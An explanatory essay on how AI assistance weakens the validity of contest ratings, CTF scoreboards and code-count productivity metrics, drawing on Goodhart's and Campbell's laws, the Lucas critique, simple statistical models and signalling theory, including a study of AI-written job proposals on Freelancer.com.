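# How metrics of skill and productivity lose validity when AI automates the work they measure

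## What contest ratings, hacking scoreboards and code counts were meant to measure

In 2026 the top fifty teams in picoCTF, a large online hacking competition aimed at students, all finished with the same perfect score, so the organisers could rank them only by how quickly they reached it. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Mellon University institute that runs the competition, gives AI assistance as the most likely reason for the perfect scores.

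A competition score is a proxy metric, a number that is easy to record and that people use in place of something harder to observe, called the target quality. For a hacking competition, the target quality is skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and for a count of code changes, it is the value of what a programmer or team produced. To the extent that these proxies worked, it was because a high number usually required the skill or effort it stood for. AI systems that solve contest problems and write code weaken that link, because a person can now get the same number with much less of either.

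Validity is how well the evidence supports a given conclusion drawn from a score, so whether a metric is still valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *Defining Productivity*, a lesson on measuring programmers' work, uses the related term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture. That definition is useful, but it can lead people to ask whether a metric is valid in general, which they can't answer until they say what the metric is for. The number of code changes a team completes in a week is decent evidence of how much checking its reviewers have to do, but poor evidence of who deserves a promotion. Kearns and colleagues make a similar point about hacking challenges. The same set of challenges can be used for a worldwide scoreboard, where the organisers cannot see how anyone works, and for a classroom scoreboard,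 where people can watch one another, but the two sets of results have to be interpreted differently.

Suppose a contestant uses a language model in every contest. Their rating then reflects assisted scores (results obtained with AI help, whether or not the rules allow it). It may predict their next placing very well if the help continues, but it may be nearly worthless as evidence of unassisted skill, meaning what they could do alone.

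### The Codeforces rating

Codeforces is the largest and most influential website for competitive programming, in which people race to write short programs that solve algorithmic problems. A round lasts about two hours and has about five problems. An automatic judge runs each submission against hidden tests and returns a verdict at once. After the round, the site updates each contestant's rating using a method adapted from the Elo system used in chess.

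Elo starts from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A 200-point lead makes the exponent −0.5, and the expected score comes to about 0.76. A 400-point lead gives about 0.91.

A Codeforces round can have thousands of contestants, unlike a chess game, which has two players. In *Open Codeforces Rating System*, the site's founder, writing as MikeMirzayanov (2015), explained how the site uses comparisons between pairs of contestants to predict where each will place. A contestant's expected place is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival will finish ahead. Before one round in 2015, the system calculated an expected place of about 1.7 for a contestant rated 3503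 and about 10.7 for another rated 3029.

After the contest, the system takes the geometric mean of each contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have predicted that place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway towards it. For example, someone expected to come 100th who comes 25th has a geometric mean of 50, so their rating moves halfway to the one that would have predicted 50th place. A final correction keeps the sum of all the changes at or slightly below zero, to stop ratings from inflating.

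A Codeforces rating measures a contestant's position relative to the field. The system uses the points scored on problems only to rank contestants, as a user explained under an earlier post in which MikeMirzayanov introduced the rating. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. If all contestants improved by the same amount, through practice or through AI, their ratings would hardly move. If only some of them took up AI, the others would tend to lose rating points without having become worse at programming.

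Codeforces sorts ratings into ten titled tiers. A Newbie has 1199 points or fewer, an Expert at least 1600, a Grandmaster at least 2400 and a Legendary Grandmaster at least 3000. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *FAIR* that contestants and researchers treat these labels as a short summary of skill. They add that universities and technology firms prize strong performers in programming contests, that recruiters seek out medallists, and that Google and Meta have run their own contests. They also report that AI developers have adopted the Codeforces rating so widely that it became the de facto standard for grading how well a language model programs.

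People rely heavily on this one number, for uses that require different things of it. A rating is useful to a recruiter only if contest ability carries over into a job. An AI developer who quotes a model's rating invites the same inference about the model, but Pan and colleagues caution that high ratings for new models rarely bring direct benefits in real software development.

Treating a rating as evidence of a person's skill assumes that the person worked alone. To enforce this, organisers of the big on-site contests search participants at the door and put them on a local network with no internet access. Codeforces contestants mostly compete from home or a campus, without such controls. The rating also had problems before AI. About a decade ago, a user complained under the same post that the site left a rating unchanged if its owner registered for a round and then submitted nothing. Contestants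 could read the problems, try a hard one in private, and submit only if it went well. Their ratings would then overstate their skill, even without outside help.

### Points and places in hacking competitions

Picking a winner is simpler in a capture-the-flag competition, or CTF. Teams solve challenges to find secret strings, called flags, and submit them for points. In a Jeopardy-style CTF, the challenges are separate and fixed, and teams choose which to attempt. In an attack-and-defence event, teams attack one another's live systems while protecting their own. The scoreboard adds up each team's points, and where the challenges are fixed, the total has a maximum.

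Many people compare teams across events using CTFtime, a website that keeps an international ranking. CTFtime's *Rating is counted per-year* lists the ranking's inputs, chiefly a team's points, the winner's points, the team's place and a weight for the event. The weight is partly a matter of opinion, since according to CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?* it comes from a vote among teams, from earlier years' weights or from the site's administrators. Neither the organisers nor the winning team may vote.

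The scoreboard that CTFtime (2024) published for LA CTF, an event with 1,074 teams, gives an idea of how these ingredients combine. The winners had 19,071 points and received 49.86 rating points. The runners-up had 17,090, about 90% of the winning score, but received only 34.81, about 70% of the winners' rating points. The published figures for the top three teams fit a simple rule:

rating points = event weight × (team's points / winner's points + 1 / place)

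with an event weight of 24.93. Under this rule finishing order matters a great deal near the top. Imagine an event in which fifty teams get everything right. The first fraction equals 1 for all of them, yet the team in first place would earn twice the event weight and the team in fiftieth place barely more than the weight itself. The whole difference would come from the tie-break, which is usually time.

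CTFtime has already fixed this rating once, for reasons unrelated to AI. Until 2017, every event added to a team's total, so a team could climb by entering more competitions. Since then, only a team's ten best results each year have counted.

Kearns and colleagues write that educators long assumed CTF performance reflected knowledge, persistence and the ability to use tools well under time pressure, and that observers treated first place in a global event as a proxy for skill at the highest level. Teachers have set up more than 14,000 classrooms on the picoCTF platform. Candidates for security jobs also list placings on their CVs, although a team's placing is only indirect evidence of any one member's skill.

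The contestants behind these results also had help from automated scanners, scripts and public collections of known exploits. Kearns and colleagues argue that such tools sped up particular steps while a person still had to direct the work, so a tool-assisted result could remain good evidence of skill. By that argument, whether an AI-assisted result is good evidence of skill depends on how much of the directing the AI takes over.

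### Lines, commits and pull requests

Code counts come from logs of programmers' work rather than from contests. The systems that store code record each change, so the changes are easy to total. The oldest count is lines of code. Two others are commits, which are recorded bundles of changes, and pull requests (PRs), which are proposed sets of changes that a programmer submits for review. When the reviewers accept a PR, somebody merges it into the project. Managers have used all three counts to judge engineers, and now also use them to judge whether an AI tool was worth buying.

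Unlike a Codeforces rating, a count of merged PRs doesn't depend on how other people perform, so everyone's count can double at once. The count has no maximum. It also has no fixed unit, because the person being measured decides whether to submit a change as one PR or five.

Code counts are meant to measure productivity, which is harder to define than the skill a contest tests. *Defining Productivity* points out that a ten-line repair can be worth more than a thousand-line feature, and that a decision made today may affect the number of faults six months later. The counts also miss much of the work, such as reading code or helping a colleague. One field study that the lesson cites followed 20 developers for two weeks and found that they spent roughly a quarter of their working day coding. The SPACE framework, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, therefore divides productivity into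 five dimensions: satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Lines, commits and PRs belong under activity, so a manager who looks only at them misses the other four dimensions and may harm them by pushing for more activity.

The lesson also works through a case that has since become common. A manager adopts an AI coding assistant, sees merged PRs per week rise by 20%, and announces that productivity has risen by 20%. But the developers may have split their work into smaller PRs. The manager also has no comparison group, so the rise could equally be due to a change in the team or its planning.

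### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

People who discuss how metrics fail nearly always cite Goodhart's law, but the British economist Charles Goodhart's original claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a blog about central banking, is Goodhart's own account of its origin. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Of the several ways to define that quantity, each country tended to pick the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on a limited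 set of observations.

The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper is about the audit of British universities, and it extends the idea from money to the assessment of people and institutions. One of its examples is an exam grade. The more everybody expects a student to get an upper second, the less an upper second distinguishes one student from another. Something similar happened at the top of the picoCTF scoreboard.

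The shorter wording of Goodhart's law omits that his "regularity" was a relationship between a quantity that banks could observe and a state of the economy that they could not. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects to the shorter wording because a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure. A health service that wants to eliminate smallpox can likewise safely count smallpox infections. In both cases the target is the thing that people care about. The objection is right, but Goodhart's law still applies to contest ratings and code counts, because neither skill nor the value of software can be measured directly the way temperature can.

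The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a related conclusion independently, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives him priority over Goodhart. Campbell's law says that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, a police force under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes can stop recording the complaints it expects to leave unsolved, which improves the figure but makes the policing worse. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* says that Goodhart's law describes the value of a measure, while Campbell's describes the pressure and corruption that a measure brings with it. The second half of Campbell's law matters here because contests also train people and code review also helps teams catch mistakes, and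 both functions can suffer along with the number.

Later writers have stretched these ideas a good deal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say the term has perhaps become ambiguous, and they separate four mechanisms that people group under it. As Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell word it, the trouble starts when people use a number to steer or reward. None of the three mentions the number becoming easier to produce, which is the change AI brings.

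The distinction matters most for code counts, which were considered a poor measure long before language models could write programs. In the early 1980s, Apple measured its programmers by lines of code per day. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the company's QuickDraw graphics library, switched to a faster algorithm that took 2,000 fewer lines and reported −2000 on his timesheet, so an improvement to the product counted as a large loss. Commit and PR counts have similar faults, since they reward people for splitting work into small or trivial pieces. Showing that a rising code count is weak evidence of useful output therefore proves little about AI, because it was already weak evidence. A critic who blames automation has to show that the count used to carry some information about the work and now carries less.

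## Which variants of Goodhart's law apply to automation

A metric can stop being informative for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimising a proxy, that is, systematically pushing it towards higher values, makes its statistical relationship with the goal collapse. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and keeps the options whose M is above a threshold. The regulator might be a central bank, a recruiter or an engineering manager.

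### The four variants

The regressional variant occurs whenever a measurement is imperfect. If the metric M is the goal G plus random noise, the people with the highest M tend to have both high G and good luck. A recruiter who interviews only the ten highest-rated contestants on Codeforces will therefore find them, on average, a little less skilled than their ratings suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure can avoid this. AI enlarges the effect if some contestants have better help than others, because the help adds points unrelated to skill.

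In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so it would predict storm damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane. A hacking competition with a maximum score has a similar limit, called a ceiling effect. More points usually mean more skill, but they can't separate teams that tie on a perfect score, as in picoCTF. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in competitions run by the company Hack The Box, two teams cleared every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The company also changed the set of challenges over those years, so AI may explain only part of the rise.

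In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who sees that students' results on two tests are correlated and then trains everyone in general test-taking. Results improve on both tests, but the correlation weakens because it was partly due to differences in test-taking ability.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A merged pull request had been fairly good evidence that a colleague had read the change, but the company's decisions made it weaker evidence. This doesn't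 mean the code got worse, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, engineers were no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. LeadDev's *The 8 software engineering metrics AI broke* (2026) describes a coding version called "tokenmaxxing". Some organisations set targets for how much AI their engineers used, measured in tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Engineers then ran up their token counts just to meet the target. The equivalent in a contest is someone who secretly has a model solve the problems to gain rating points.

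All four variants can affect the same metric at once. Only the adversarial variant requires the person being measured to want a higher number. In the other three, the pressure can come entirely from whoever uses the number to choose or manage.

### When nobody aims at the number

People often confuse two explanations for an inflated metric. Somebody may be aiming at it, like a programmer who splits a change into five pull requests because the manager counts them. Or people may have changed how they work for reasons unrelated to the metric, like a programmer who uses an AI assistant to save time and has never seen the team's dashboard. The count rises in both cases, but abolishing the dashboard won't bring it back down in the second.

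*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example that helps to separate the two. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might restrict ring sales, but this would fail because people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Steele argues that the correlation is real but depends on the institutions of its time. Suppose instead that couples started printing their own rings at home. Ring sales would stop predicting weddings, even though nobody had tried to control or manipulate anything.

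The best-known analysis of how statistical relationships change without anyone gaming them is the Lucas critique, from the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Economists were fitting large models to past data and using them to predict the effects of new policies. They treated next year's economy as a function of its present state, policy and chance, with fixed coefficients. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise decisions people made under the old policy. When the policy changes, people decide differently, and the coefficients change too.

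One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of their product rise can't immediately tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising, so they hedge by producing somewhat more. As long as inflation varies around a steady average, a statistician will find that higher inflation goes with higher output. But if the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. This happens even though the sellers are only trying to run their businesses and have no interest in the statistician's estimate.

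Lucas accepted that the models of the day forecast the next few quarters well, but objected that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Likewise, a contest rating that forecasts results well in rounds where contestants use AI may poorly predict how a contestant would do if the organisers banned it.

Lucas's critique is an imperfect fit for automation because it concerns changes in policy. He said in a footnote that coefficients could also drift for other reasons, such as technological change, and the arrival of a model that solves contest problems is a change of that kind. The way contestants adapt to the model is closer to his main argument. A beginner may decide not to learn number theory if a model can handle it, while a strong contestant may spend more time on the problems that models still get wrong. Organisers therefore can't correct assisted ratings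 by subtracting a fixed AI bonus, since the bonus would change as contestants adapted.

### Two models of an assisted score

A simple model gives an idea of how much information automation can remove by itself. Suppose a contestant's score is

S = (1 − a)K + aT + e

where K is the contestant's own skill, T is the quality of the AI tools they have access to, e is luck, and a is the share of the work that the tools do. K and T are independent and each has a variance of 1, while e has a variance of 0.25. The correlation between score and skill is then

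(1 − a) / √((1 − a)² + a² + 0.25)

If everybody has the same tool, T is a constant and the a² term disappears. The table also gives the chance that the more skilled of two random contestants gets the higher score, assuming skill, tool quality and luck are normally distributed.

| Automated share a | Correlation of score with skill, unequal tools | Chance the more skilled contestant scores higher | Correlation, same tool for all | Chance the more skilled contestant scores higher |
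|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 85% | 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 57% | 0.37 | 62% |

Giving everyone the same tool makes the contest fairer, but at a = 0.8 the correlation still reaches only 0.37. An extra unit of skill now adds only a fifth as many points as before, while luck matters as much as ever, so luck affects scores more than the remaining differences in skill do. Organisers could in principle compensate by holding more rounds: if luck is independent from one round to the next, the average of 25 rounds would be as informative as a single round used to be. With unequal tools, more rounds would hardly help, because the same people have the better tools every time, and the correlation could never rise above about 0.24.

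The linear model assumes that AI dilutes everybody's skill by the same proportion. A floor model makes a different assumption:

S = max(K, A) + e

Here A is the level of work the machine can do alone, and contestants submit either their own work or the machine's, whichever is better. Everyone below A gets the same score apart from luck. Above A, each unit of skill raises the score as much as it would without AI. If the machine is one standard deviation better than the average contestant, 84% of contestants become indistinguishable by score, and the overall correlation between score and skill falls to 0.28. Among the other 16%, the correlation is 0.67, the same as it would be in that group without AI. In the linear model with equal tools and a = 0.8, it would be 0.18 in that group.

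The two models therefore disagree about whether the top of a scoreboard still reflects skill. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) supports the floor model for the hardest competitions. It reports that AI alone could not solve most of the challenges at events like DEF CON and hxp, and that these challenges still decided the winners. One reason is dynamic scoring, under which a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it. But that was the situation in April 2026, and the floor keeps rising. At DEF CON in August 2025, teams solved two challenges with major help from language models. By that December, AI could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges without human help.

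Hack The Box ran a more direct comparison in November 2025, when AI-augmented and human-only teams attempted the same challenges. According to Help Net Security, the AI-augmented teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The floor model predicts a smaller advantage at the top, although in its pure form the advantage there should vanish. A ceiling could also shrink the advantage, since a team that has already solved most of the challenges has little room to improve. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. It also reports that the AI-augmented teams were three to four times as fast and that their speed advantage was larger among the strongest operators, which the floor model can't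 explain. A scoreboard that breaks ties by time may therefore measure the tools of the strongest teams, even where the number of challenges solved still measures the people.

### What heavy-tailed errors add

Both models assume that luck follows a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when both value and error are light-tailed, a very high total most likely comes from a moderately large amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is so rare. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total is more likely to come from one enormous error.

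El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the correlation between goal and measure changes when only the candidates with the highest measured values are considered. They assumed the error is independent of the goal. With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a goal that has a maximum, it is exactly zero beyond some threshold, so stricter selection brings no benefit. They call this weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the correlation can become negative, which they call strong Goodhart.

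The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the larger an error already is, the further it can be expected to overshoot. Suppose two programmers both clear a very high bar, one mostly through good work and the other mostly through error in the measure. The weaker programmer needed a larger error to clear the bar, and a larger error on average also puts them further above it. Among those who clear the bar, the weaker programmers therefore tend to have the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to select fewer than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would, by their estimate, require a correlation of 0.99995.

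In practice, the size of the error may depend on the goal. For instance, AI help may add more to a weak contestant's score than to a strong one's. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the measure still improves the goal even as the correlation between measure and goal fades, a case they call benign. In their heavy-tailed example, the largest errors go with the lowest values of the goal, so stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

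These results are more worrying for code counts than for contest scores. A contest with a maximum score limits how large an error can be, but a programmer who runs many AI agents at once could submit many times as many pull requests as a colleague. If those extra pull requests have little to do with value, one would expect a negative correlation at the top of a pull-request leaderboard. Both papers are theoretical and don't establish whether errors in real code counts have such heavy tails.

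### Whether untargeted automation counts as Goodhart's law

Some would say that Goodhart's law doesn't apply when nobody is gaming the metric, and Goodhart's own work gives them good support. His original wording refers to pressure "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) presents a formal model in which people manipulate the data, at a known cost, after someone has built a prediction rule. AI could enter such a model by lowering the cost of manipulation, but the manipulation would still be deliberate.

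In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart writes that some breakdown in the monetary relationships was to be expected after the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property crash of 1973–74, but that the extra breakdown in the targeted measures was remarkable. AI is a similar outside disturbance, which would have upset the old relationships even if nobody had targeted the metrics. To separate the two effects, one could compare commit counts at companies that reward commits with counts at companies that don't. A rise common to both would be due to AI, and any additional rise where commits are rewarded would be due to Goodhart's law.

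LeadDev argues that gaming a metric used to require deliberate effort but is now "a side effect of normal tool use". An executive at Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, told LeadDev that AI-generated code was about 20% larger on average than human code. If that holds for comparable tasks, a team that switched to AI would see its line count rise by about a fifth without anyone trying to raise it. LeadDev is right that this can happen, though "gaming" is the wrong word for an effect nobody intends.

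Goodhart effects can occur even when no contestant is gaming a score, because a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranking is also optimising. The linear model can separate the recruiter's effect from that of automation. With no AI, the correlation between score and skill is 0.89 across the field but falls to 0.64 within the top-scoring tenth, which is the regressional effect. With unequal tools and a = 0.8, the correlation is 0.21 across the field and 0.09 within the top tenth. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the fall from 0.21 to 0.09 is a Goodhart effect, but the fall from 0.89 to 0.21 is not, because optimisation didn't cause it.

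The narrower usage is therefore better, mainly because it helps identify the right remedy. A manager who stops rewarding pull requests removes the reason to split them, but does nothing about the volume of code that AI produces. To learn about unassisted skill again, someone has to observe people working without AI. The effects of rewards and of AI will often be hard to separate, since some people start using AI partly because their employer rewards high counts.

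A metric can also lose information without its use causing harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth reserves the term "proxy failure" for cases in which maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse by the standard people care about. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty but maximise only happiness, and end up with a total value of about 4.25. They are worse off if they began with three units of each, but slightly better off if they began with two, even though they ignored half of what they valued. Similarly, a team that uses AI to merge twice as many pull requests may be producing better software than before, even if the count has become a worse guide to which members did the valuable work.

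### Whether the score now measures a new skill

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by an experienced competitor, argues that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill cleanly. Other competitors reply that directing AI is also a skill, which the scoreboard now measures. In the linear model, they are treating T as a person's ability to get good work out of a tool rather than their access to one. At a = 0.8, the score correlates with T at 0.83, so it would be good evidence of this skill.

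The old and new skills may also overlap. Hack The Box researchers quoted by ITPro say that AI is most valuable when the person directing it already understands the problem, because that person still has to choose an approach and judge the output. If so, K and T are not independent. A correlation of 0.5 between them raises the correlation between score and unassisted skill at a = 0.8 from 0.21 to 0.57. An assisted score would then still reflect unassisted skill to a fair degree, as well as the new skill.

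But the argument works only if differences in T come from skill. A contestant who can pay for a better model or more agents also has a high T. If organisers remove those advantages, the remaining differences come from how well contestants direct their agents, and these may shrink as agents need less direction. Include Security describe a set-up in which a co-ordinator restarts any agent that gets stuck and passes on what other agents have discovered. When software also does the co-ordinating, differences between contestants with the same software will be mostly due to luck.

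A new interpretation of a rating also needs its own evidence. A recruiter who wants people who can supervise AI should check whether those with high assisted ratings supervise it better on unfamiliar work. Past success in hiring people with high unassisted ratings can't establish this, because those ratings measured something else.

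## Signalling theory and its test in hiring markets

A recruiter who shortlists people by contest rating usually can't watch them do the job first, so the recruiter assumes that a high rating takes much more work from someone who lacks the ability. Economists call earning the rating a signal, an observable act from which others infer a hidden quality. A signal is informative when it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality. Unlike the variants of Goodhart's law, signalling theory deals directly with how hard the proxy is to produce, which is what AI changes.

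### Spence's model with numbers

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education when productivity becomes visible only some time after hiring. His "critical assumption" was that signalling costs, which include time and mental strain as well as money, are lower for more productive people. If everyone had the same costs, everyone would choose the same education in response to the employer's pay offer, and the employer could learn nothing from it.

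Here is his example with rounder numbers. Suppose an applicant gains 100 if the employer believes they are able. Each unit of the signal costs an able person 1 and anyone else 2. The employer assumes that applicants who reach some level L are able and the rest are not. An able person nets 100 − L by reaching the level, so they will do it if L is below 100. Anyone else nets 100 − 2L, which is negative if L is above 50. Any required level between 50 and 100 therefore separates the two groups. At a level of 75, the signal costs an able applicant 75 and anyone else 150, so only able applicants acquire it.

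If AI cuts both costs to a tenth and the employer still asks for a signal of 75, able applicants can reach that level for 7.5 and the others for 15, so everybody does. The employer hires some of them, discovers that many are not able, and stops trusting the signal. These hires contradict the employer's old beliefs, which were an equilibrium in Spence's terms only as long as the resulting hires kept confirming them.

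In general, the required level must lie between 100 divided by the unit cost for less able workers and 100 divided by the unit cost for able workers.

| Situation | Unit cost to the able | Unit cost to others | Levels that separate | Least the able must spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 50 to 100 | 50 |
| AI cuts both costs tenfold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 500 to 1,000 | 50 |
| AI also closes most of the gap | 0.1 | 0.11 | 909 to 1,000 | 91 |
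| AI makes the costs equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | none | – |

If both costs fall tenfold, the signal still works, but the employer has to require ten times as much of it. No employer can require a score of 500 on a test with a maximum of 100, so the test runs into a ceiling effect, as picoCTF did. A count of pull requests has no maximum, so a manager could require ten times as many, but somebody would then have to review them all. Able workers would save nothing, because they would still have to spend at least 50 to stand out.

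The difference between a signal's cost to able workers and its cost to less able workers matters more than the size of either cost. If the cost is only a tenth higher for less able workers, a separating level still exists, but reaching it uses up at least 91 of the 100 that able workers stand to gain. If the costs are equal, any level that attracts one group also attracts the other. Predicting how AI will affect a signal therefore requires knowing whether AI helps less able workers more than able ones.

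The separating levels also depend on the size of the prize. If AI cuts both costs tenfold and the prize falls from 100 to 10, the separating levels are again 50 to 100. So a contest that nobody uses for hiring could stay informative even after AI has made a similar contest with jobs at stake uninformative.

Losing a signal isn't always harmful. Suppose half the applicants are able and the required level is 75. After signalling costs, the able end up with 25 and the others with nothing. If signalling became impossible and the employer paid everyone the average, 50, both groups would be better off and the employer would pay the same in total. Spence noted that in his example the less productive group always loses from signalling and the more productive group may lose too. But his example leaves out the benefit of matching people to suitable jobs, which is the main reason employers want the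 information.

### Differences in the ability to game

Spence's applicants differ only in ability, so in the best case the employer can infer it exactly from the signal. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in two ways. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, such as the rating they would earn if they competed purely for fun. Their gaming ability is how easily they can raise the number that others see. An observer can't tell how much of a high number comes from each. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, the number becomes more informative about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

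A follow-up by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), uses a version simple enough to calculate with:

observed number = natural action + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is how strongly the decision depends on the number, and m is how easy the number is to manipulate, which AI increases. If natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally across people, the correlation between the observed number and the natural action is 1 / √(1 + (mβ)²). It is 0.89 when mβ is 0.5, 0.71 when mβ is 1, and 0.45 when mβ is 2. The number loses information because people differ in gaming ability. If everyone had the same ability, all the numbers would rise by the same amount.

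The employer can respond by giving the number less weight, which also gives people less reason to game it. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a decision-maker much like an employer starts with β = 1, the right weight for data that nobody has manipulated. People begin to game the number, the decision-maker re-estimates the weight, people adjust again, and the process settles at β = 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision-maker would do better to commit to a still lower weight, such as 0.6, even though re-estimating it from the resulting data would give about 0.75. Under the assumptions used for the correlations above, the lower weight reduces the average squared error by about 9%.

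If AI then doubled m, the weight would settle at about 0.52 instead of 0.7, and the correlation between the number and the natural action would fall from 0.84 to 0.72. The signal would get worse but not collapse, because employers would trust it less and people would put less effort into inflating it.

A single recruiter can't do much with this advice. If one firm out of hundreds ignores contest ratings, contestants will still inflate them, and the firm loses information its competitors use. Frankel and Kartik also point out in *Muddled Information* that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. For example, when recruiters start to look at contest ratings, contestants have more reason to inflate them, and the ratings become less useful to the organisers who created them.

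The prediction that higher stakes make a number less informative doesn't always hold. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a Brazilian standardised test that similar students took either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which fits the idea that wealthier families paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. The ability to game a test can evidently go together with whatever helps people succeed later. This partly supports the competitors who argue that an assisted score measures a useful skill of its own.

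### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested Spence's account on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The data cover about 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a tool that let paying members generate a proposal with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

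Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job by having a language model grade it against the job post on nine criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details and understood the goal of the task. The other four were more generic, such as relevant experience and clear English. The tailoring criteria counted double, and the final score ran from 0 to 18. A proposal got no tailoring points if it was more than 96% identical to another one by the same worker. In a check on a small sample, the gap between the model's grades and a human reader's was no larger than the gap between two human readers' grades.

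Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and their application. This measure is crude because a worker may open a post and do something else before applying, and about 30% of applications had no usable time. They dropped times above 12 minutes or below 4 seconds. Before ChatGPT, the average time was about a minute and a half.

In that earlier period, employers were willing to pay for tailoring. Raising an application's score by one standard deviation increased the worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was around $149. This effect came from the tailoring criteria, and the generic criteria had no measurable effect. Applications that workers spent longer on also scored higher, even among applications by the same worker.

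Among hired workers, those who had spent longer on their application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. The proposal score also predicted five-star reviews, but its coefficient shrank by 41% once Galdin and Silbert controlled for this effort. Employers could not see effort directly, so a tailored proposal worked much like education in Spence's model. Writing one took little time, but enough to deter many applicants.

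### What happened to the premium

The average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in jobs posted after late March 2024, and proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9. Over the same period, the premium for a one-standard-deviation higher score fell 42%, from $25.67 to $14.85. The effect of each point on hiring fell by nearly two-thirds, because the scores had also become more spread out. Proposals therefore still differed after AI came into use, and employers could still tell a tailored one from a generic one, but the difference had become less useful to them.

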